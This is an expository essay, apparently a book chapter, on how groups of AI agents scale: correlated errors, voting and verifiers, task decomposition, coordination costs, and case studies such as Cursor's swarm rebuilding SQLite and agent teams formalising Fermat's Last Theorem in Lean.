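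Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same thing on a much larger scale. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder for a company to assemble a panel that is both strong and diverse.

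These shared errors also weaken models as verifiers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the work of others, and this overrated models that were less accurate than the marker. If the marker would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. The problem was worst when both models came from the same company, which suggests that copies of a model would be poor judges of each other's work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI system built for judging.

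Some of the apparent agreement on errors comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the official answer was mistaken. Faulty answers are unlikely to explain most of the agreement. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best of its 15 models scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

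### The Ringelmann effect

The agents described so far worked alone. They might do better if they could discuss the problem and correct each other's mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with teams of up to 30 agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, show that each person contributes less as the group grows.

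In these teams, each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the other agents' answers. The most common final answer became the team's. Two control conditions separated the effect of discussion from the effect of trying again. In *self-correction*, each agent saw its own earlier answer presented as a colleague's. In the *noise* condition, each agent saw answers to unrelated questions.

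Bertalanič and Fortuna tested models on 724 hard multiple-choice questions from university and professional subjects, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and 1,017 arithmetic word problems. They ran the full experiment on three small models from different families, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They ran narrower checks on a larger Qwen model, a reasoning model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and teams that mixed the three small models. In all, they examined 44 combinations of model, test and condition.

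Their law allows the correlation to change with the number of agents, N. They set ρ = c × N^(−β), and the formula for effective team size becomes

effective team size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The constant c measures how alike the agents are, and β measures how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the similarity doesn't fall, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With β = 0.25, a large team needs about sixteen times as many agents to double its effective size. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is 1 or more.

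To measure effective size, they looked at how varied a team's final answers were. A team counts as one agent if everybody gives the same answer, and as 30 if all 30 answers differ. For Qwen2.5-7B, Bertalanič and Fortuna obtained these values:

| Test | Condition | c | β | Effective size of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University and professional subjects | Discussion | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
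| | Noise | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science | Discussion | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| | Noise | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems | Discussion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| | Noise | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.4 |

When β is near zero, adding agents to a team of 30 adds almost no variety. This was true in every condition on the multiple-choice tests. The agents gave almost identical first answers to the university and professional questions before any contact with each other, so discussion was not the main cause. The experiment's low randomness setting, which makes copies of a model more alike, may be part of the reason.

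On arithmetic, discussion did reduce variety, from an effective size of about 6 to 1.8. But most of the lost variety was in wrong answers, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether agents were right or wrong together, β was close to zero on arithmetic too, with or without discussion.

Discussion made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tests. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from about 10% before revision to 26% with discussion and 28% with self-correction, so the improvement came from reconsidering the problem. Agents did learn from each other, and in teams of ten on the arithmetic problems they switched from wrong to right about 18 times as often as from right to wrong. But they also converged, and after discussion all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer to 48% of the graduate-level science questions, compared with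 11% in the noise condition. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) likewise found that groups of small models can become confident of false claims, and that it makes little difference which agents can talk to which.

Only mixing model families raised the highest effective size a team could reach. It lowered c on all three tests, and the maximum rose from 1.2–1.7 to 1.8–2.9, which is a real but small gain for a team of 30.

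Stronger models had even higher values of c, up to 1.00 for the reasoning model. But c counts agreement as redundancy even when the answer is right. The reasoning model was right 87% of the time on its own, so its copies agreed mostly because they were right. The higher values are therefore weak evidence that better models make worse teams.

Fitted to Qwen teams of two, three and five agents, the law predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. But extrapolating it to a million agents would be unjustified, because the agents in these experiments lacked tools, separate roles and anything to check their answers against, all of which a real AI organisation would have. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect tools and verifiers to reduce the correlation, but they did not test this.

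### How selective a verifier has to be

Repeated attempts lift a group above its members if the members sometimes find the right answer and the group can recognise it when they do. How good the verifier has to be depends on how rare right answers are. Each answer starts with some odds of being right, and passing a check multiplies those odds by

(chance that a right answer passes) ÷ (chance that a wrong answer passes)

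For 99% of the answers that pass to be correct, the verifier must be 99 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one if the model is right half the time. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, the verifier must be about 100,000 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. A proof checker can meet that standard, so a company with a million researcher-level instances could prove theorems that any one of them would almost always fail to prove. Ordinary software tests may not meet it, and a panel of models that shares the researchers' blind spots almost certainly won't. If the company can only choose answers by vote, repeated attempts help on questions where the right answer is already the most common one.

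## Dividing one task among many agents

The agents in the last section all attempted the same problem from beginning to end. An organisation can also give each agent a different part of the problem, which computer scientists call *decomposition*. One agent splits the task and assigns the parts, other agents carry them out, and the results must then be checked and combined.

Suppose the company with a million researcher-level instances wants to rewrite a large accounting program in a newer programming language. One agent reads the old program, lists its modules and writes down what each module must pass to the others. A different agent then writes each module and runs the tests. Reviewers look for mistakes the tests miss, and a last agent combines the modules into a working program. Most of these agents don't need to understand the whole program, but the first one does, because if it divides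 the program badly, good work on the modules won't fix the problem. A limit on the single model might therefore matter more for dividing the task and combining the results than for doing the parts.

### Checking every step

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

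Dividing the task doesn't fix this by itself. A hundred agents who take one step each will fail as often as one agent who takes all hundred, if their error rates are the same. The benefit comes from being able to check each step before the next one starts. If three agents attempt each step independently and the majority decides, the chance that a step goes right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%

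A run of 100 such steps succeeds about 97% of the time but takes three times the work. If three agents instead each did the whole task alone and voted only at the end, at least two would get it right only about 30% of the time, which is less often than a single agent would.

The same arithmetic suggests how an organisation might complete tasks that are too long for a single model to manage. In November 2026, the best public model succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks that take a person 27 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, that model completes any one hour's work about 97.5% of the time. Making three independent attempts at each hour's work and taking a majority vote would raise its success rate on the whole task from 50% to 95%.

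Counting matching answers rarely works on real projects, because two programmers who both do an hour's work well will write different programs. The company then needs some other verifier, with all the difficulties described in the last section.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate then fell to zero as disks were added.

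The system, called MAKER, gave every move to a separate agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each agent saw the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. Several agents voted on each move until one answer led by k votes. If an agent is right with probability p and the right answer has only one rival, the chance that the vote goes right is

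1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a required lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that to 99%, at an average of just over four votes per move. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only five or six. Voting at each step is so powerful because the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But like any vote between two answers, it works only if p is above one half.

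GPT-4.1 mini usually made about one error in a thousand moves, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error.

The main danger was that the votes on a move would share the same mistake. If the model were more likely to be wrong than right on one move in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and voting would fail on most of them. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding suspect answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

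The size of the parts matters as much as the voting. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves and a vote counted only when all 1,000 matched, the same reliability would cost over 10,000 times as much at a 1% error rate, because agents would rarely produce the same sequence. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise attributes MAKER's success to combining very small parts with cross-checking. The theory doesn't extend to agents that debate in ordinary language, because their arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

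Few tasks divide as neatly as this one. The size of a step was obvious, and all an agent needed from the previous one was a few numbers describing the position. The agents could compare answers exactly, and combining the results meant writing the moves in order. Every agent also received a strategy that solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it to test whether agents can *execute* a plan separately from whether they can devise one, and they acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. The agents could probably have supplied the strategy themselves, since it is the one that models most often suggest when asked, but in research, finding the strategy may be most of the work.

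The experiment is strong evidence that a group can be far more reliable than its members at work that somebody already knows how to divide. A model that fails after a hundred moves can be part of a system that makes a million, so this limit on individual models does not apply to the group.

### The part that cannot be shared

MAKER used over a million agents, but they had to make the moves one after another because each move starts from the position left by the previous one. Only the votes on a single move could run in parallel.

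Most tasks fall somewhere between this and a pile of unrelated jobs. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out in 1967 what this means for machines with many processors, and the same reasoning applies to agents. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 5% of a task must be done in sequence. Twenty agents would finish the task about 10 times as fast as one agent, 100 agents about 17 times as fast, and 1,000 agents about 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many agents there are, because the sequential part still takes as long as before, which is about 18 days if one agent would need a year for the whole task.

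Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task. A company with more agents can take on larger tasks, which may have a smaller sequential share. For example, planning a review of 10,000 programs takes little longer than planning one of 100. But if the company wants one particular result as soon as possible, extra agents soon have nothing to do.

A more detailed way to find the limit is to draw the task as a network in which each step waits for the steps it depends on. The task can finish no sooner than the chain of steps that takes the longest. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents working through such networks. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. The longest chain contains roughly a thirtieth of all the work, so even unlimited agents could finish only about 30 times as fast as one. Chai based the networks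 on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. In both, the best result lay more than 90% of the way down, so agents could not have reached it early by exploring more widely near the top.

Agents that work in parallel use extra tokens because they duplicate each other's work and have to keep each other informed. Toby Ord estimates in his essay *Swarm Scaling* that a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the group could finish in half the time.

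More generally, Ord finds that multiplying the number of agents by 10 is worth as much as giving a single agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. Writing this factor as 10^λ puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the relation continued to hold, 1,000 agents would be worth one agent with 27 to 125 times the tokens. Economists use the same kind of parameter for human researchers who "step on each other's toes". Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

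On this account, a swarm saves time but uses more tokens than a single agent would. One agent could achieve anything the swarm can, given enough tokens and time. If the single agent's performance levels off however many tokens it uses, so does the swarm's. Clark, however, expects that agents that learn to coordinate well could yield larger returns than this.

Saving time can be reason enough to use many agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks get longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes an early example, in which the Chinese AI company Moonshot trained a coordinating agent to create specialised helpers and run them in parallel, while the helpers' weights stayed fixed. The group finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It also scored 78.4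 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, against the single agent's 60.6.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Testing whether a group works better than one agent, or just uses more compute, requires giving both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) did this for 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. All the systems had the same tools, instructions and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

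They compared a single agent with four types of team. In an *independent* team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without checking them. A *centralised* team has a coordinator that assigns the work, checks the results and combines them. In a *decentralised* team, agents debate until they agree. A *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and some direct contact between agents. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

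| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Fixing real software issues | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
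| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the result depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another can go through company filings and a third can study operations, which gives the coordinator better material than a single agent would have gathered. In the Minecraft tasks, which involve crafting an object from a recipe, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the ingredients and crafts the object in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

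Coordination also used up the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. Kim and colleagues estimate from these averages that turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which would mean about 157 turns for a team of ten. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. In a side test with up to nine agents, teams using one Google model did best with seven agents, while teams using a stronger one gained little beyond five when they had a coordinator.

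The paper's best-known result is that adding agents tends not to help if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule fitted 94% of the combinations of model and task set. The paper describes it as its most robust finding, but the evidence for the exact number is thin. The threshold is calculated from two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result that holds up best under the paper's strictest test is a different one, that teams do well where single agents do well. Office work is also an exception to the rule, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb for small budgets, but there is no reason to treat it as a constant.

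In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent teams failed 63% of the time overall, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The study's widely quoted figures, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, are not ratios of failure rates. They are estimates, based on the tokens in each agent's record, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The comparison still supports checking results before combining them, but the benefit is much smaller than those figures imply.

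Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the way the team coordinates. It explains about 37% of the variation in results they had held back (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% by chance.

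On the web research tasks, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than those with weak workers and a strong coordinator, for models from all three companies. This goes against the expectation that the coordinator needs to be the most capable member. The result may depend on the task, as it is fairly obvious how to divide a search for information.

### What equal budgets leave open

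Kim and colleagues provide good evidence that splitting a small, fixed compute budget among agents often worsens results. But the company with a million researchers has far more compute than one agent can use well, and must decide whether to use the rest to run more agents.

A budget of 4,800 tokens is about 3,600 words, including the agents' reasoning. Four agents that share it have about 900 words each, so it's not surprising that a few messages crowd out the work. For comparison, o3 wrote roughly an encyclopaedia's worth of text on a single visual puzzle. The same messages would use a negligible share of a budget that large, though a long project would also need more of them.

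Once extra compute hardly improves a single agent's performance, the fair comparison is between that agent and a group that uses ten or a thousand times as much compute. The group could do better in this comparison even if it would do worse than the agent at every equal compute budget. Ord's relation suggests that the group would only reach the same plateau sooner, but MAKER is a counterexample for tasks that divide cleanly. Neither result shows whether a group can exceed the plateau on the large class of tasks that divide badly.

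The models in Kim and colleagues' tests also had no special training in teamwork. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to spend years learning how to organise groups of agents, as they had with companies, but that he was wrong because newer models are learning to do it themselves. *s³* (2026) offers more systematic evidence. It trained groups of agents together without telling them which roles to take or how to communicate. These groups beat independent agents with the same training and token budgets, and kept an advantage when they had more agents than in training.

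The reward scheme made a large difference. Agents that shared a reward learned to exchange information efficiently and explore different possibilities, while agents that were rewarded individually had an incentive not to cooperate. The comparison was with independent agents, so it shows that training improves a group but doesn't show that a trained group would beat a single agent with the same budget.

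### How many agents are too many

Two studies from 2026 varied group size in smaller steps. They measured different things, but both found a curve that changes direction at fewer than ten agents.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written, and the first agent then gave the answer. With small models of 7 or 8 billion weights, groups consistently did worse than one agent. With models of about 70 billion weights, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as the group grew. In one test, a Qwen model's accuracy on abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

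Li and colleagues tested whether larger groups did worse because their discussions were too long for the model to follow. They added meaningless text to make every group's discussion the same length, and the curve kept its shape. The algebra figures above come from this version. But each subject had only 17 questions, repeated three times, so at the peak, the group of four gave only four more correct answers out of 51 than the group of eight. The decline on logical reasoning is more convincing, because a Llama model's accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Group size mattered less on questions that mainly require knowledge.

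These agents all discussed the same question instead of dividing it, so the study measures the drawbacks of talking but not the main benefit of working in parallel. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) studies something closer to real division of labour. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In the study, groups of 1 to 32 agents, with roles that included architect, engineer and project manager, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system.

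The number of tokens per agent fell as the group grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents, and then rose. The minimum was at six for a cinema booking system and close to eight for the other applications. A simple model of costs produces the same kind of curve. Suppose a project has a fixed cost F, each of n agents adds a cost a, and coordination adds a cost c × n². Then

cost per agent = F/n + a + c × n

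The first term falls as more agents share the fixed cost, while the last term rises, so the average cost is lowest at n = √(F/c). The total cost, however, rises with every agent. Wu and colleagues also found this, so a team of eight cost more in total than a team of one. In their results, the average cost was lowest at eight agents and rose with each agent after that. This does not show whether eight agents wrote better software or finished sooner.

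These studies and Kim and colleagues' side test all indicate that communication can grow faster than the group and eventually outweigh what new members contribute. Their similar numbers do not establish a common best size, because one measures accuracy on a fixed budget, another measures accuracy on a growing budget, and the third measures tokens per agent. The similarity may be partly a coincidence.

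They also don't show that organisations of agents must stay small. A group of eight has 28 pairs of members, a group of 32 has 496, and a group of a million has about 500 billion, but members don't all need to talk to each other, just as employees of a large company don't. If each coordinator managed eight others, seven levels below the top would be enough for two million agents, and no coordinator would have to read more than eight reports at a time. Each level would add delay and leave out some detail, which matters most when a problem at the bottom should change the plan at the top.

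Some evidence from larger groups also supports this. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen Qian and others, whose agents passed information only along the links of a network. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as the system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, instead of falling after the first few. Companies have also used large groups of agents outside controlled experiments. Davenport (2026) reports in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on one mathematical problem in 2026. Lin recounts in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from finished software.

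## The same models under better organisation

When a large group of agents produces poor work, the models may be too weak or the group may be badly organised. Either could explain why the web browser that Cursor's agents built in January 2026 was rough, even though they worked on it for days. According to Fortune (2026), hundreds of agents worked as planners, workers and judges, across millions of lines of code. The software developer Simon Willison says that a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

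To separate the two explanations, Cursor's engineers had to change the organisation and keep the models the same. They did this in July 2026 with a different task, writing the database program SQLite from only its 835-page manual. They gave an old and a new version of the swarm the same models and the same amount of time.

### Planners and workers

Lin, who wrote Cursor's account of the experiment, describes a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small units of work at the leaves. Planner agents split the goal into pieces and delegate them, but never write code. The worker agents that carry out the pieces do no planning.

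A single agent has to keep the whole tree in its context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. It either concentrates on the current piece and loses track of the goal, or keeps track of the goal and does the piece badly. Lin suspects that swarms can grow mainly because they avoid this problem, and that working in parallel matters less. The experiment can't settle this, because the browser swarm already had planners and workers. Cursor instead changed how they avoided interfering with each other's work.

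In the old swarm, two planners with no information about each other would design the same component twice, in different parts of the program. Planners in the new swarm must make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and must ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. Other planners in the old swarm had information about each other but made conflicting decisions, and kept reversing each other's changes. The new swarm records decisions in shared design documents. Any code that relies on a decision carries a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent reconciles them.

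Workers had similar trouble when two of them changed the same file at once. One would usually overwrite the other's change or give up its own. A neutral third agent now resolves these conflicts. Many of the conflicts occurred in a few popular files that kept growing because no agent was responsible for keeping them small. Workers can now flag an oversized file, and the system then blocks new changes to it until an outside agent splits it up.

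Agents had also learned to leave the core of a program alone even when it needed to change. Cursor now allows an agent to make a focused change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and adapts its work.

Two more additions deal with mistakes that build up over a long run. Reviewers, which can run on different models, check the work with different amounts of information. Some see everything a worker did, some see only its output, and some see only the finished program. Agents also maintain a short guide to what surprised them, which every new agent receives when it starts so that it doesn't have to rediscover the same things.

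None of these changes requires a more capable model. Many resemble what human software teams already do, and human engineers worked them out by watching the old swarm fail. The engineers introduced the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### Old and new swarms on the same task

The agents had no internet access, and Cursor withheld SQLite's source code, its tests and the program itself. Cursor graded each attempt with a suite of millions of database queries whose correct answers are known, without telling the agents that the suite existed. It tried four combinations of models. GPT-5.5 both planned and did the work in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned, and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model made by Cursor, did the work.

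| Measure | Models | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed by four hours | All four combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Conflicting changes | Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

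With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new one. But 1,173 different agents edited the old swarm's most contested file, and its 54 components included three separate versions of the part that handles SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor stopped the run because the conflicts were accelerating. The new swarm passed 80% of the tests in four hours with the same model.

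All four combinations eventually passed every test under the new organisation. The old swarm also passed every test with Fable 5 as planner, but it took longer and wrote more than six times as much code. With Opus 4.8, it passed 97%. The Grok 4.5 agents may have needed the new organisation to finish at all, but Cursor stopped their old run, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered.

Cursor sells the product it was testing, and it chose a task that it already knew the old swarm struggled with. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of notes on a personal website, adds that the test covered one task in one domain, with an unusually good test suite. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had very likely seen it in training, even though they could not look it up. The suite checks whether queries return the right answers, which is only part of what people need from a database. *Cursor Rewrites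 SQLite* (2026) reports that quite a few people nevertheless took the result to mean that AI had successfully rewritten SQLite.

These objections weaken any claim about how good the database is, but they matter much less for the comparison between the two swarms, because both had the same manual and the same models, including whatever those models remembered. The seventyfold difference in conflicts is also too large to be explained by luck.

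However, this comparison is between two swarms, so it doesn't show how a single agent would have done. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents where one would perform better, which fits what Kim and colleagues found with small budgets.

### Which jobs need the strongest model

The four combinations produced work of similar quality at very different costs. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 with Composer workers cost $1,339. Workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second, so 97% of the saving came from using cheaper worker models. Planning cost roughly $1,200 in the first case and $900 in the second.

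Lin concludes that only a few parts of a large task need a frontier model, including first dividing it up, making the design decisions and weighing some of the trade-offs. Once a strong planner has turned an ambiguous goal into explicit instructions, a weaker model only has to follow them.

A stronger planner did not always make the whole project cheaper. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. But its workers used several times as many tokens as those working under Opus, and the whole run cost substantially more. Perhaps its plans left the workers with more to figure out, but Cursor doesn't explain the difference.

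A newer model can do worse in an organisation built around older ones. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but the newer model took its instructions more literally than the other models did and fell into runaway spirals. The engineers had no time to rewrite the instructions, and changing them for one model would have made the comparison unfair.

All this is good evidence that workers can be weaker models, but it is no evidence that planners can be, because Cursor used a frontier model, never Composer, as the planner in every run. Kim and colleagues found that a weak coordinator can be good enough, but they found this in web research, which is much easier to divide than work on a database engine.

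### Training the coordinator

Cursor's engineers wrote their rules by hand. Moonshot instead trained its coordinator, a model called Kimi K2.5, which produced the gains in speed and accuracy described in the last section. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains the method. The coordinator can start a helper, just as it can call a tool, and training teaches it when doing so is useful. Moonshot reports groups of up to 100 helpers taking 1,500 coordinated steps.

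A coordinator rewarded just for running many helpers might learn to start useless ones. Moonshot therefore uses a measure called *critical steps* in training, which distinguishes real parallel progress from the running of unnecessary helpers.

Training changed the coordinator's weights, so this is not quite a case of the same model in a better organisation. A hundred helpers can also use far more tokens than one agent, so some of the higher score may come from extra compute.

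Running more helpers at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the *parallelism rate*, which is the average number of helpers running at once, and the *parallelism gain*, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the models tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had at least as high a parallelism gain with slightly fewer helpers running. Kimi's extra helpers were presumably waiting for each other or repeating work.

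### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest projects so far have been in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. *Formalising* the proof means writing out every step in a proof-checking language such as Lean. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days.

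Anthropic reports that the agents had some success in early attempts but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. These attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. Researchers built Prove2Me at Columbia University's DAPLab, which describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

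An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones and post them on the platform. Other agents can then ask which unproved statements are ready to work on. Each statement is in its own file, separate from its proof, so many agents can work without editing the same text. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can find out whether somebody has already proved what it needs. This way, no agent has to remember the whole project. The finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

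Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't detect when an agent is trying to prove something false. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anybody worked on it. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes several of these checks. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the mistake by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma, and the agent that had approved it found the error in its own reasoning and decided to post a correction.

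The checking worked here partly because the second agent used a different *method* from the first. Both were agents of the same kind, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that such agents should be poor at checking each other. Cursor's swarm also varies its reviewers, by showing each one different parts of the record. The Fermat agents had Lean as a further safeguard. A false lemma that got past every reviewer would have wasted time, but Lean would have kept it out of the finished proof.

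The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step they had estimated at weeks took just over two hours, largely because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But the agents started from a published proof, a large library of formalised mathematics and files adapted from two earlier projects. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, called the result extraordinary. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing from it about mathematics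 itself.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the feat in November with a simpler arrangement. One lead agent and 999 helpers worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They had ordinary programming tools, a shared file store, and a database for claiming tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work. They took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, used a third as many output tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

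The larger team may not explain the rerun's success, because several other things had also changed. The model was newer, and the agents received 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the first project had proved, so much of the planning was done before they started. The rerun does show that a thousand agents can coordinate through general-purpose tools when they have a good outline. Each agent produced about two million tokens on average, whereas Kim and colleagues gave each entire team 4,800.

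Anthropic also had to organise the computers the agents ran on. When it ran teams of 100 agents on one shared computer, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It therefore gave each of the thousand agents its own virtual machine.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version in October. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's mathematicians and engineers, had written 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

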